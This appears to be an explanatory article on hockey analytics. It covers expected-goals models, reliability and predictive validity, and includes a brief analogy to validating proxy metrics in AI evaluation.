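# Do expected goals predict future results better than goals and shot counts, and what does the answer mean for validating AI evaluation proxies?

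## What are goals, shot attempts and expected goals, and what is being asked of them?

Expected goals (xG) is a statistic in ice hockey and soccer that weights each shot by its estimated chance of becoming a goal. A shot from a few feet in front of the net adds much more to a team's total than one from long range. The sum over a game or a season estimates how many goals average shooters would have scored from the same shots. In hockey, people often credit the idea to Alan Ryder, who proposed a measure of shot quality for the National Hockey League (NHL) in 2004, according to *Expected by Whom?* (Noel, 2025). HockeyStats' *Expected Goals* dates the statistic's popularity to October 2015, when the analysts Dawson Sprigings and Asmae Toumi published their own model. Since then, xG has replaced plain shot counts as the usual way to judge teams and skaters.

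Supporters of xG often claim that a team's expected goals so far predict its future goals better than its past goals or shot count do. The NHL's *Analytics with Alison Expected Goal Models*, for example, says that the probability of the puck going in predicts scoring better than overall shot volume does. The claim sounds odd at first, because goals decide games and a team's past goals seem the natural guide to its future ones.

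### How much scoring there is in a hockey season

Each hockey team normally has five skaters and a goaltender on the ice. When a referee sends a player off for a penalty, that player's team plays with one fewer skater for a few minutes and the opponents have a "power play". Noel describes five-on-five as the default and most common state of the game. Analysts usually count only what happens at five-on-five, or at even strength more broadly, which adds four-on-four and three-on-three. The NHL gives two reasons in its primer on these statistics: teams play most of each game at even strength, and even-strength play is the best indicator of how they regularly perform.

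NHL teams played an 82-game regular season from 1995-96, and the league has lengthened it to 84 games from 2026-27. Analysts who split an 82-game season in half compare one set of 41 games with the other.

Hockey teams score few goals. In 2025-26 the two teams in a game combined for 6.3 on average, the second-highest rate in 31 seasons (Scheig, *NHL 2025-26 Season Trends*, 2026). The differences between teams are small compared with the effect of luck in a single game. Through 11 April, Colorado had scored the most goals, 295 in 79 games, and Calgary the fewest, 204 in 79 (NHL, *2025-26 Statistics Release*, 2026). That is a gap of a little over one goal a game, about as much as one deflection off a skate can add to the score.

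Shots are far more plentiful than goals. In *Hockey Player Performance via Regularized Logistic Regression*, Gramacy, Taddy and Tian (2015) downloaded the league's play-by-play records, including playoffs, for the 11 seasons played between 2002-03 and 2013-14 (a lockout cancelled 2004-05). They counted three kinds of event in all game situations.

| Event | Count | Events per goal |
|---|---|---|
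| Goals | 69,449 | 1 |
| Unblocked shot attempts | 1,034,154 | about 15 |
| All shot attempts | 1,329,679 | about 19 |

These records contain about 19 shot attempts for every goal. Goals are even scarcer in five-on-five data, which leaves out the more than 35 percent of goals scored on power plays or in other situations with uneven numbers or an empty net.

### The measures

A goal total is an outcome count, which tallies the result itself. Shot attempts and expected goals are process metrics, which measure what led up to the result.

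Hockey analysts call the count of all shot attempts Corsi. It includes shots on goal (both goals and saves), shots that missed the net and shots that an opponent blocked. Fenwick is the same count without blocked shots. The NHL's primer explains that the blogger Tim Barnes named Corsi after Jim Corsi, a goaltending coach in Buffalo. Fenwick is named after another blogger, Matt Fenwick, who left out blocked shots because he regarded blocking shots as a skill.

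Corsi and Fenwick add 1 for every attempt, while expected goals adds the probability that the attempt becomes a goal. A statistical model estimates that probability from the shot's distance, angle and type and from what happened just before it. According to MoneyPuck, a website that publishes such a model, a rebound shot from directly in front of the net may be worth 0.5 expected goals, and a shot from the distant blue line by a short-handed team 0.01. Most hockey models give blocked shots no value because, as Evolving-Hockey's *General Terms* explains, the league does not record where the shooter was standing. Expected goals in hockey is therefore usually a weighted version of Fenwick rather than Corsi.

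There is no official xG model and each site builds its own, so a finding about "expected goals" strictly applies only to the model tested. Noel, for example, leaves out shots that missed the net as well as blocked ones. Evolving-Hockey suspects that the public models give much the same totals, but adds that nobody has properly investigated this.

Analysts usually turn all these counts into shares. A team's share is its own count divided by the count for both teams in its games:

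share = for ÷ (for + against)

GF% is a team's share of goals, CF% its share of shot attempts (Corsi), and xGF% its share of expected goals. A team at 50 percent is level with its opponents. In the 2013-14 season, the Los Angeles Kings took 3,888 shot attempts at even strength and allowed 2,957, for a CF% of 56.8, the highest in the league. The Toronto Maple Leafs had the lowest, at about 43. Season-long CF% falls within a fairly narrow range, so a difference of two or three points between teams is notable.

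Trailing teams attack more and leading teams defend more, so a good team that is often ahead tends to have a lower share of shot attempts than its quality would suggest. Analysts correct many published shares for the score and for home-ice advantage.

### One game, three answers

Suppose Red beats Blue 3 goals to 1. The figures below are invented, and the number in brackets is the value a model gives each shot of that kind.

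| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Close-range shots (0.30) | 4 | 2 |
| Middle-distance shots (0.10) | 8 | 11 |
| Long-range shots (0.02) | 20 | 35 |
| Blocked shots (0) | 8 | 12 |
| **All shot attempts** | **40** | **60** |
| **Expected goals** | **2.4** | **2.4** |
| **Goals** | **3** | **1** |

Red's expected goals are 4 × 0.30 + 8 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.02 = 2.4. Blue's are 2 × 0.30 + 11 × 0.10 + 35 × 0.02, which is also 2.4.

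Red had 75 percent of the goals, 40 percent of the shot attempts and 50 percent of the expected goals. Red played better by goals, Blue played better by shot attempts, and the teams were even by expected goals because Blue's extra attempts came mostly from far out. Red scored 0.6 goals more than expected and Blue 1.4 fewer. One game cannot show whether these differences came from skilled shooting, good goaltending or luck.

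Such differences can last for weeks. Early in one season, the analytics site Hockey Graphs ranked Eastern Conference teams by points won and by share of shot attempts. The New York Rangers were 3rd by points and 14th by attempts, and the Carolina Hurricanes were the reverse. Hockey Graphs expected both to move toward the middle of the standings. It argued that goals are rare and come in streaks, so a hot or cold spell can take a long time to even out, while attempts build up a large sample much sooner.

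### Correlation, R² and reliability

Testing such an expectation requires statistics over many teams. The next example, also with invented figures, gives four teams' shares of shot attempts in the first and last 41 games of a season.

| Team | First 41 games | Last 41 games | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 49 | 48 |
| B | 48 | 47 | 49 |
| C | 52 | 53 | 51 |
| D | 54 | 51 | 52 |

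Correlation measures how closely two columns of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one falls as the other rises, in a perfect straight line) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both rise together in a perfect straight line). The correlation between the first and second columns here is 0.71. Teams that were above average in the first half were also above average in the second, but their order changed.

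R² is the fraction of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from another accounts for. Someone who knew nothing about the four teams could guess the average, 50, for each of them in the second half. Those guesses would miss by 1, 3, 3 and 1 points, and the squared misses add up to 20. The best straight line through the data halves each team's first-half distance from 50, which gives the predictions in the last column. These miss by 1, 2, 2 and 1 points, and the squared misses add up to 10. Knowing the first half removes half of the squared error, so R² is 0.5. With a single predictor, R² is the correlation squared (0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5), so a respectable correlation of 0.5 gives an R² of only 0.25.

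Reliability, which hockey writers often call repeatability, is the fraction of the variation in a measure that reflects lasting differences rather than chance. Analysts estimate it by correlating the measure with itself over two separate sets of games, as in the table. If the teams themselves did not change between the halves, and chance played an equal part in both, the correlation of 0.71 is the estimate, without squaring. About 71 percent of the variation in these half-season shares would then reflect lasting differences, and the rest would be luck.

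A measure can be highly reliable and still useless for forecasting goals. The average height of a team's players, for example, would barely change from one half of the season to the other, and it might have almost nothing to do with scoring. In *Are Scoring Chances Better Than Corsi?*, Drag Like Pull therefore tests both whether each statistic repeats and whether it predicts future goals. To test prediction, an analyst replaces the second column of the table with each team's share of goals in the last 41 games and recalculates R². The new R² measures predictive validity, which is how well a measure forecasts a later outcome that wasn't used to compute it.

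### Describing past games and predicting future ones

A statistic that serves the first purpose well may serve the second poorly. StatsBomb's soccer article *The Dual Life of Expected Goals Part 1* (2018) uses assists, the passes that set up goals, as an example. Assists help describe how a team scored, but someone who already knows the team's goals learns nothing more from them about how good the team is. Goal difference, by contrast, does help predict who will win later matches.

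Expected goals can be used both to describe past games and to predict future ones, but its name obscures the first use. HockeyStats would have preferred the name "shot quality", because "expected" suggests that the measure exists only to predict. HockeyStats argues that a team's share of expected goals would still be extremely useful even if it had no value for forecasting. In the invented game, the even split of expected goals fairly describes the chances that night, regardless of what Red and Blue do next month.

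Figures about past games are easy to mistake for forecasts. MoneyPuck's "Deserve To Win O'Meter" uses the scoring chances from a game to estimate how likely each team would have been to win with average goaltending on both sides. Teams that finish a game above 50 percent on the meter have won that game 64 percent of the time. This is evidence that the meter describes games reasonably well, but not evidence about the next game, because the scoring chances include the goals that decided the result. MoneyPuck says that the meter is not meant as a prediction.

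### Better than goals, or better than shot counts?

The popular claim that expected goals predict future results better involves two comparisons that writers often conflate, one with forecasts based on past goals and the other with forecasts based on an unweighted count of shots.

Expected goals could predict future results better than past goals do just because it draws on about 15 times as many events, which might make it steadier. A model that gave every unblocked shot the same value of 0.07 would have this advantage too, and its shares would be identical to Fenwick shares. Only a comparison with shot counts can show whether the weights, which take all the modeling, improve predictions.

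The gain over goals splits into two parts:

(R² of xG − R² of goals) = (R² of shot counts − R² of goals) + (R² of xG − R² of shot counts)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that past goals predict future goals with an R² of 0.15, shot counts with 0.22 and expected goals with 0.24. Expected goals then beats goals by 0.09, but 0.07 of that comes from counting shots and only 0.02 from weighting them. Fenwick is the best shot count for this comparison because it leaves out blocked shots, as expected goals usually does. Corsi includes them, so a difference between Corsi and expected goals could come from the weights or from the missing blocked shots.

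Published judgments differ on whether shot attempts predict better than goals, and on whether expected goals predict better than shot attempts. Drag Like Pull reports that two well-known xG models improved on Corsi, though by much less than Corsi improves on goal difference. Macdonald, Lennon and Sturdivant (2012), in *Evaluating NHL Goalies, Skaters, and Teams Using Weighted Shots*, found that weighted shots were a good indicator of future performance but no better than traditional statistics. Gramacy and his co-authors valued shot attempts for the larger sample, but had seen no evidence that attempts predict a team's performance better than goals do.

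### The same choice in AI evaluation

People who test AI systems also often use a proxy, a measure that replaces the outcome they care about, called the target. The target may be rare, such as a harmful action that a system takes once in many thousands of runs, or noisy, such as passes and failures on a short list of hard tasks. Many proxies are graded scores, which take values between pass and fail, such as the probability that a language model gives to the right answer or partial credit for the steps that an AI agent completed before it got stuck. Passing a task is like scoring a goal, completing a step is like attempting a shot, and an estimated chance of success is like expected goals. An evaluator who adopts such a proxy needs to know whether it predicts later passes and failures better than past passes and failures do, and whether the grading adds anything that a simpler count would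 not.

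## How does an expected-goals model give each shot its weight?

An expected-goals model weights each shot by its chance of scoring, estimated from past shots. The modeler collects several hundred thousand past shots, with the distance, angle and other details of each, and whether it became a goal. A statistical method finds the formula that best estimates the chance of scoring from those details, and the modeler applies that formula to new shots.

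Ryder's 2004 paper on shot quality used data from the 2002-03 season and accounted for distance, shot type and rebounds, among other factors. Keith Lyons' *Alan Ryder* (2020) describes a later model by Ken Krzywicki, which covered the 2005-06 season. Its five inputs were distance, shot type, manpower, whether the shot was a rebound and whether it followed an opponent's turnover. Krzywicki used logistic regression. According to Evolving-Hockey (2018), the best-known public models kept using that method until Peter Tanner of MoneyPuck switched to boosted trees.

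### The logistic formula

Logistic regression first gives each shot a score, z, by multiplying each detail (x) by a coefficient (b) and adding up the results:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

It then converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where e is about 2.718

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a large negative score gives a probability close to 0. Here is a small model with invented coefficients, in which an angle of 0 degrees means straight in front of the net:

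z = −1.2 − 0.04 × distance in feet − 0.015 × angle in degrees + 0.7 if the shot is a rebound

| Shot | Distance | Angle | Rebound? | z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 feet | 20° | No | −1.9 | 0.130 |
| B | 50 feet | 40° | No | −3.8 | 0.022 |
| C | 10 feet | 20° | Yes | −1.2 | 0.231 |

For shot A, z is −1.2 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −1.9. A team that took 12 shots like A, 25 like B and 2 like C would have 12 × 0.130 + 25 × 0.022 + 2 × 0.231, or about 2.6 expected goals for the game.

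The rebound coefficient of 0.7 doubles the odds of a goal, which are the chance of scoring divided by the chance of not scoring. The probability rises less, from 0.13 to 0.23. HockeyViz's *Magnus 6*, a model by the analyst Micah Blake McCurdy, gives similar figures for the 2021-22 season. A rebound raised the odds of a goal by 94 percent, a quick attack from another zone by 71 percent and an ordinary power play by 35 percent.

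A computer searches for the set of coefficients that makes the recorded results most probable. For each candidate set, it multiplies together the predicted chance of a goal on every shot that scored and the predicted chance of no goal on every shot that did not. It chooses the set with the largest product, though many modelers add a penalty that pulls extreme coefficients toward zero.

Each coefficient describes the effect of one detail when the others stay the same. McCurdy (2018), in *The Magnus Prediction Models*, found almost no difference between slap shots and wrist shots once his model accounted for location. Slap shots rarely score because players take them from far away. The same model gives a 30-foot wrist shot from straight in front an 8.6 percent chance of scoring, slightly above the historical rate of six to eight percent from that area.

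### Boosted trees

In the invented formula, ten extra feet lower z by 0.4 for every kind of shot. In real games, the effect of distance or angle may vary with the kind of shot. Macdonald and colleagues thought that a wide angle would matter less on rebounds and tipped shots, because the goaltender often has no time to get into position. They had to add terms to their formula for these combinations. Decision trees can learn such combinations from the data.

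A decision tree sorts shots by a series of yes-or-no questions. It might separate shots from within 20 feet from all others, and then split the close shots into rebounds and the rest. Each group at the end gets its own number. A single tree is crude, so gradient boosting adds up many of them:

1. Every shot starts with the same prediction, such as 6 percent.
2. The computer compares the predictions with the results and fits a small tree to the errors. Close rebounds score far more often than 6 percent, so this tree raises their z.
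3. It adds a fraction of that correction to the predictions, measures the errors that remain and fits another tree to them.
4. It stops when more trees no longer improve predictions for shots that it has held back.

The logistic function then turns the total into a probability, as before. Evolving-Hockey's even-strength model had 189 trees, each with up to six successive splits, and was trained on 537,519 unblocked shots over seven seasons. Distance was the first split in the vast majority of the trees. Such a model is harder to interpret because it has no coefficients. Analysts can chart how much each input contributes, but the chart does not show the direction or size of that input's effect.

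### Inputs

Most public models use much the same information, all of it from the league's play-by-play records:

- **Distance and angle**, which modelers calculate from the recorded position of the shot.
- **Shot type**, such as wrist shot, slap shot, backhand, tip or wraparound.
- **Rebounds.** Macdonald and colleagues counted a shot as a rebound if it came within two seconds of another shot and from less than 25 feet away. HockeyViz allows three seconds and sets no distance.
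- **The previous event**, including what it was, where it happened and how long before the shot. MoneyPuck's *Pre-Game Prediction Model* (2025) divides the distance between the two events by the time between them. The resulting speed replaces separate labels for rebounds and rushes.
- **Manpower.** Evolving-Hockey fits separate models for even strength, power plays, short-handed attacks and empty nets.

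Scoring rates differ widely between game situations. The 2026 model in the software package nhlscraper divides shots into six situations. In its data for the three seasons to 2025-26, about 6 percent of five-on-five shots scored, compared with 10 percent on power plays and 55 percent at an empty net.

### Calibration, AUC and log loss

An expected-goals model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often shots go in. For example, about 10 of every 100 shots that it rates at 0.10 should be goals. Analysts often just compare a season's total expected goals with its total goals. This is a weak check because a model that gave every shot the league's average scoring rate per shot would also pass.

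AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen goal above a randomly chosen non-goal. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Suppose a model rated two goals at 0.13 and 0.02, and three saves at 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. The first goal outranks all three saves and the second outranks one, so the model orders four of the six pairs correctly and its AUC is 0.67. AUC depends only on the order, so halving every probability would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged.

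Log loss depends on both how the model ranks the shots and the probabilities themselves. Each shot's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and the log loss is the average penalty. For shot A (0.13), the penalty is 2.04 if it goes in and 0.14 if it stays out. A lower log loss is better, but the scale depends on how common goals are. In a test by Hockey Graphs where 5.5 percent of shots scored, giving every shot that probability produced a log loss of 0.213, so a log loss of 0.18 is a moderate improvement over knowing nothing about the individual shots.

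Younggren and Younggren (2020), in *Expected Goals in Hockey*, compared several methods on the same data. The brothers, who run Evolving-Hockey, got these results on later seasons (2018-20):

| Model | AUC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 0.732 | 0.205 |
| Ryder's model | 0.744 | 0.203 |
| Logistic regression | 0.766 | 0.198 |
| Boosted trees | 0.776 | 0.195 |

Boosted trees beat guessing by 0.28, and a model using only shot distance beat it by 0.23. Further inputs and better methods, developed over sixteen years, brought a real but much smaller gain.

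In *NHL Expected Goals (xG)*, the analyst Patrick Bacon (2020) used boosted trees to model shots from 14 seasons, 2007-08 to 2020-21, and tested each model only on games left out of its training. Across all situations, the AUC was between 0.760 and 0.775 in every season, and at even strength it reached 0.783. An AUC of 0.77 means that if you pair a goal with a shot that didn't score, the model ranks the wrong one higher in 23 of 100 pairs. On power plays the AUC was only 0.68 to 0.72, and Bacon concluded that public models miss a lot of important context there.

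### What public data leave out

The makers of four public models told the Seattle Kraken's *Analytics with Alison* that they wanted to include passes, screens (players who block the goaltender's view) and the goaltender's position, but had no public data on them. Evolving-Hockey gives the example of a two-on-one attack in March 2018, in which Filip Forsberg passed across the front of the net and Viktor Arvidsson scored. Its model gave the shot a 17 percent chance of scoring because the records showed a close shot but not the pass. An attack that ends without a shot adds nothing to expected goals, a gap that some soccer models try to fill.

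Hockey Graphs measured how much the missing information improves a model's predictions. Corey Sznajder recorded passes, screens and odd-man rushes (attacks in which the attackers outnumber the defenders) by hand for about 72,000 shots in 1,085 games from 2016-17 and 2017-18. Hockey Graphs trained boosted trees on 70 percent of these shots and tested them on the rest. With the usual play-by-play inputs, the AUC was 0.774 and the log loss 0.182. Adding Sznajder's data improved the AUC to 0.797 and the log loss to 0.178.

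The average gain was modest, but ratings of individual shots changed a lot. One shot's rating rose from 16 to 51 percent because it ended an odd-man rush and followed a pass that forced the goaltender across the net. Distance was still by far the most important input. Hockey Graphs had no exact times or positions for the passes, so full tracking data might produce a larger gain.

### When scoring rates change

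A formula can go out of date even if it fitted the seasons it was trained on well. Bacon first trained his model on older seasons and tested it on newer ones, as most modelers do. His expected goals were 100 to 300 below the actual goals in each season. He traced the shortfall to the NHL reducing the maximum size of goaltenders' pants before 2017-18 and of their pads before 2018-19, which meant more shots were going in from the same places.

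Bacon solved this by training only on the new era, the seasons from 2017-18 on. He removed 100 games at a time, trained the model on the rest and ran it on the 100, until he had covered every game. Expected goals then stayed within about 3 percent of actual goals.

This method uses later games to rate earlier ones, so it can't be used during a season. nhlscraper trains each season's model on the previous three seasons, and its estimates have errors like Bacon's. Goals exceeded expected goals by 2 percent in 2017-18 and 3 percent in 2018-19, then fell almost 4 percent short in 2022-23.

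If a model underrates every shot by the same percentage, a team's share of expected goals doesn't change, because both teams' totals shrink in proportion. But the error distorts goaltender ratings, because an average goaltender seems to allow more goals than he should.

The way the NHL records shots also changes. In October 2019 the Younggrens noticed that the data placed many shots too far from the net. Wagar (2019), in *Inaccurate shot location data sends ripples through hockey analytics*, described a puck that Ryan Johansen poked in from almost on the goal line, which the league recorded as a nine-foot shot. At that point 24 of the 31 teams had scored more than their expected goals. The league later corrected the problem, according to TSN (2021).

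A slower change affects which shots count as on goal. Hockey Analysis' *Are changes in NHL Shot Data Tracking hiding ...* (2025) found that the league recorded 5.8 percent of unblocked five-on-five shots from the crease, the painted area directly in front of the net, as misses in 2015-16 and 21.1 percent in 2024-25. Hockey Analysis suspects, but could not confirm, that puck tracking now identifies shots that the goaltender stopped but that would have gone wide. Recording these shots as misses instead of saves leaves Fenwick unchanged but removes them from the data for any model that uses only shots on goal.

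### Scorekeeper bias

Scorekeepers in each arena enter the shot locations, and those in some arenas consistently record longer or shorter distances than those in others. Ryder raised the problem in 2007, in a paper he called a "Product Recall Notice" for his own model. He found the bias "brutal" at Madison Square Garden, the New York Rangers' arena, and far from trivial elsewhere. He advised keeping the method but relying on figures from road games, which come from many different scorekeepers.

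Later modelers tried to correct the distances instead. Bacon compared the average distance of all shots, by both teams, in a team's home games with the average in its away games. Over three seasons, the average was 2.54 feet longer in the Minnesota Wild's home games, so he subtracted that amount from every shot recorded there. A recorded distance of 30 feet became 27.46 feet. In the invented formula above, that would raise the weight of a shot at 20 degrees from 0.063 to 0.069, about 10 percent. The correction assumes that the Wild and their opponents shoot from the same distances in Minnesota as elsewhere, and Bacon called it "quite rudimentary". Michael Schuckers and James Curro's correction, which Noel also used, compares the full distribution of distances, not just the average.

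Counts of events vary between arenas too. Schuckers and Macdonald (2014), in *Accounting for Rink Effects in the National Hockey League's Real Time Scoring System*, modeled events per game over six seasons, adjusting for the teams and the average score difference. For several kinds of event, some arenas recorded consistently more, or consistently fewer, than the rest across seasons. Plain shot totals therefore need correcting as well as expected goals, and analysts can use the paper's estimates to reweight the counts.

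### Why one attack can be worth more than one goal

In a March 2017 game between Boston and Ottawa, MoneyPuck's model gave a Boston shot a 33 percent chance of scoring and the rebound an 82 percent chance. These add up to 1.15 expected goals, although a single attack can produce only one goal. The model rates each shot separately, but the rebound could happen only because the first shot had not scored.

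MoneyPuck therefore also publishes a "flurry adjusted" figure, which multiplies the value of each later shot by the chance that no earlier shot in the attack has scored. The rebound's value becomes 0.67 × 0.82 = 0.55, and the attack's total becomes 0.88, which is the chance that at least one of the two shots goes in. Because the total is a probability, it can't exceed 1.

Over a season, though, the unadjusted values still add up to the correct total. If 100 attacks each start with a 33 percent shot, and every failed first shot leads to an 82 percent rebound, the first shots produce 33 goals and the 67 rebounds another 55, for 88 in all. Unadjusted expected goals also total 88, because the 33 attacks that scored at once have no rebound to add. The adjusted values would total only about 70. The adjustment gives a sensible value for one attack, and MoneyPuck has found that it forecasts winning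 better, but total expected goals no longer match actual goals.

### Should the model know who is shooting?

Most public models rate a shot without accounting for who takes it or who is in goal. This seems to waste information, since some players clearly finish better than others. Macdonald and colleagues found that Ilya Kovalchuk scored 67 five-on-five goals over three seasons from shots worth 39 expected goals.

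That comparison works only because the model did not use the fact that Kovalchuk was shooting. If it had used his record and valued the same shots at 67 goals, it might have predicted his scoring better, but the gap that revealed his skill would have disappeared. A team's total would also mix the quality of its chances with the talent of the players who took them, instead of estimating what average shooters would have scored.

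HockeyViz includes shooters and goaltenders when it fits the model but keeps their effects separate from expected goals. In its scheme, all the skaters together create the chance, the shooter then improves or wastes it, and the goaltender tries to stop it. These shooter and goaltender effects are small on any one shot. In 2021-22, HockeyViz estimated that Ilya Sorokin, one of the best goaltenders, turned a 9 percent chance into an 8 percent chance. Over 2,000 such shots, that difference would save 20 goals.

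Player skill has only a small effect on each shot, which helps explain why adding it to the models has barely improved their accuracy. According to Noel, the shooter multiplier in Sprigings and Toumi's 2015 model improved neither log loss nor AUC, and a later attempt by Harry Shomer improved only the AUC, very slightly. Evolving-Hockey included a measure of shooting talent in its boosted-tree model, but none of the trees used it. HockeyViz added the player who made the pass, which lowered its log loss on later seasons from 0.21130 to 0.21116. That gain is doubtful because the league names the passer only when a goal is scored. HockeyViz had to guess the passer on all other shots, so the input differs between goals and non-goals.

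Noel's 2025 model is the most thorough of these attempts. It uses five-on-five shots on goal from 2010 to 2022 and has two stages. An ordinary boosted-tree model first gives each shot an expected-goals value. For each shot, Noel then looks up the earlier shots that the shooter took and the goaltender faced, starting from the previous game, and compares their goals with their expected goals. Recent shots count for more. Noel makes this comparison in three ways:

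- over all of the player's earlier shots
- over shots from the same part of the ice
- over all shots, with more weight on those most like the current one in type, location and previous event

A second boosted-tree model combines the results with the original expected-goals value. Noel trained separate models for low-skill, medium-skill and high-skill players, and tested them on the 2021 and 2022 seasons, which he had kept out of training.

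The skill-adjusted model did better in all three groups on AUC, log loss and the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for a goal, 0 otherwise). The gains ranged from 1 to 5 percent and were largest for the high-skill group, where the AUC rose from 0.724 to 0.762 and the Brier score fell from 0.085 to 0.082. The original expected-goals value was still by far the most important input in every group.

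This is better evidence for including skill than earlier attempts provided, but Noel did not try to make the ordinary model as strong as possible, so the gain might shrink against a better one. The model also leaves out missed shots, so it ignores a player's ability to hit the net. Noel tested predictions of single shots, not of a team's later goals.

MoneyPuck calculates two expected-goals figures, a basic one that ignores who took the shot and another that adjusts for shooting talent. Since January 2025, it has used the adjusted figure in its forecasts of who will win the next game.

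## How can a stand-in predict goals better than goals do?

A team's past goals depend a lot on luck, which will not repeat. Its shot attempts measure scoring less directly but depend much less on luck. Attempts predict future goals better than past goals do whenever the reduction in luck matters more than the loss of directness.

Heuer and Rubner (2012), in *Towards the perfect prediction of soccer matches*, illustrate the extreme case with coins. A player tosses a fair coin M times in each of two rounds, and a forecaster guesses the number of heads in the second. Repeating the number of heads from the first round gives an average squared error of M/2. Guessing that half the tosses will be heads gives M/4. With 100 tosses, the typical miss is about 7 heads for the first method and 5 for the second. If tosses are scoring chances, heads are goals and every team converts its chances at the same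 rate, then differences in teams' past conversion rates are pure luck, which adds error to forecasts based on past goals.

Real teams differ somewhat in how well they convert chances, so past goals contain some information that attempts lack. Whether that information outweighs the noise in goals depends on a few quantities that analysts can estimate.

### Lasting level and chance error

The usual model splits every measure of a team into two parts:

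observed measure = lasting level + chance error

The lasting level is what the team would average over an endless run of games under the same conditions. The chance error is everything else, such as deflections and shots that hit the post. Over more games the errors tend to cancel out. If L is the variance of the lasting levels among teams and C is the variance of the chance error in one game, then over N games

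variance of the teams' averages = L + C ÷ N

reliability = L ÷ (L + C ÷ N)

Analysts cannot observe L directly, but they can extrapolate to it. Heuer (2020), in *From identification of random contributions to determination of the optimum forecast*, did this for 12 seasons of the Bundesliga, Germany's top soccer league. He averaged each team's goal difference over n randomly chosen matches, calculated the variance of these averages across teams, and repeated this for many values of n. The variances fell on a straight line when plotted against 1/n. Extending the line to 1/n = 0, which represents an endless season, gave a lasting variance of 0.34. Franks, D'Amour and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-Analytics*, estimated the chance error in basketball and hockey players' statistics by repeatedly resampling a season's games at random and recording how much each player's figures changed.

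Reliability has a simpler form if h is the number of games after which luck and lasting differences contribute equally (h = C ÷ L):

reliability = N ÷ (N + h)

Cosh's *Randumbness?* reports such a figure for the NHL standings, calculated by the analyst Phil Birnbaum. Talent took 36 games to matter as much as luck when games could end in ties, and 73 games after the league began settling ties with shootouts. With h = 73, the standings have a reliability of 0.36 after 41 games and 0.53 after 82. PBS's *Why does luck play such a big role in hockey games* similarly attributes about 53 percent of an NHL team's season record to luck, compared with 12 percent in professional basketball.

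### The rule

Let X be the proxy, such as shot attempts, and Y the outcome count, such as goals. An analyst records both in one set of games and wants to predict Y in a later set.

1. The chance errors in the earlier games are unrelated to those in the later games, so X and later Y vary together only because their lasting levels do. Their covariance is ρ × (spread of X's lasting levels) × (spread of Y's lasting levels), where ρ is the correlation between the lasting levels and "spread" means standard deviation.
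2. Correlation is covariance divided by the spreads of the two observed measures.
3. The spread of the lasting levels divided by the spread of the observed measure is the square root of reliability.

The result is

correlation of X with later Y = ρ × √(r_X × r_later)

where r_X is the reliability of the proxy and r_later is the reliability of Y in the later games. When past goals predict future goals, the lasting level is the same on both sides, so ρ is 1 and the correlation is √(r_Y × r_later). Both formulas contain r_later, so it cancels out of the comparison. After squaring, the proxy predicts better exactly when

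ρ² × r_X > r_Y

The proxy accounts for a fraction ρ² × r_X of the variation in teams' lasting scoring levels. Because relevance (ρ) is squared and reliability (r_X) is not, halving a proxy's relevance reduces this fraction as much as cutting its reliability to a quarter.

Sometimes the target is neither X nor Y. A team might record five-on-five goals but care about points in the standings, which also depend on power plays. Past goals then lose some relevance too, and for a target T the rule becomes

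ρ_XT² × r_X > ρ_YT² × r_Y

Suppose the lasting level of standings points correlates at 0.9 with that of five-on-five goals and 0.65 with that of attempts. With reliabilities of 0.36 for goals and 0.84 for attempts, attempts predict points better, at 0.36 compared with 0.29 for goals.

Plant breeders use the same algebra to decide whether to select plants for one trait by measuring another. *Waterlogging Tolerance at Germination in Field Pea* defines the efficiency of this indirect selection as the genetic correlation between the traits times the square root of the ratio of their heritabilities. Heritability here is the share of variance that comes from genes rather than error, so it corresponds to reliability. The efficiency is above 1 exactly when ρ² × r_X > r_Y.

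The first step of the derivation fails if X and Y come from the same games. Every goal is also a shot attempt, so a lucky bounce that produces an extra attempt may also produce an extra goal. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) measures how much such shared error can make a proxy look better than it is. It uses an archive of 262 online experiments in which firms tried a change on some customers, with 69 quick measures as candidate proxies for a slow one. The reward from choosing proxies by their uncorrected correlation appeared to be 0.562 when data from the same customers were used to make the decision and measure its payoff, but was 0.249 when the data came from different customers.

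### Illustrative figures for hockey

The next example uses realistic counts of goals and attempts. nhlscraper's data for the three seasons to 2025-26 contain 16,881 five-on-five goals from 283,688 attempts, or about 88 goals and 1,480 attempts per team per 41 games. The talent spreads, the values of ρ and both figures for expected goals are illustrative.

If events happen independently at a steady rate, the standard deviation of their total due to chance is the square root of the average total. That is 9.4 (10.7 percent) for 88 goals and 38.5 (2.6 percent) for 1,480 attempts. Suppose that the teams' underlying rates have a standard deviation of 8 percent for goals and 6 percent for attempts.

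| Over 41 games | Goals | Shot attempts | Expected goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent spread | 8% | 6% | – |
| Chance spread | 10.7% | 2.6% | – |
| Reliability (r) | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Correlation with lasting scoring level (ρ) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| **ρ² × r** | **0.36** | **0.41** | **0.48** |

The reliability of goals is 8² ÷ (8² + 10.7²), or 0.36. Attempts have a smaller talent spread than goals, but their chance spread is so much smaller that their reliability is 0.84. Attempts predict later goals better than past goals do, although ρ is only 0.7 and about half of the variation in scoring levels is unrelated to attempts.

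The assumed reliability of goals is plausible. Objective NHL (2011), a hockey blog, estimated that luck accounted for 47, 35 and 41 percent of the variation in teams' goal ratios in three full seasons. That implies reliabilities of 0.53 to 0.65, and the example uses 0.53 over 82 games. A ρ below 1 is also realistic. JFresh found in *Percentage Luck in Hockey, Explained* that teams' shooting and save percentages are mostly random but reflect a little lasting skill, which a count of attempts misses.

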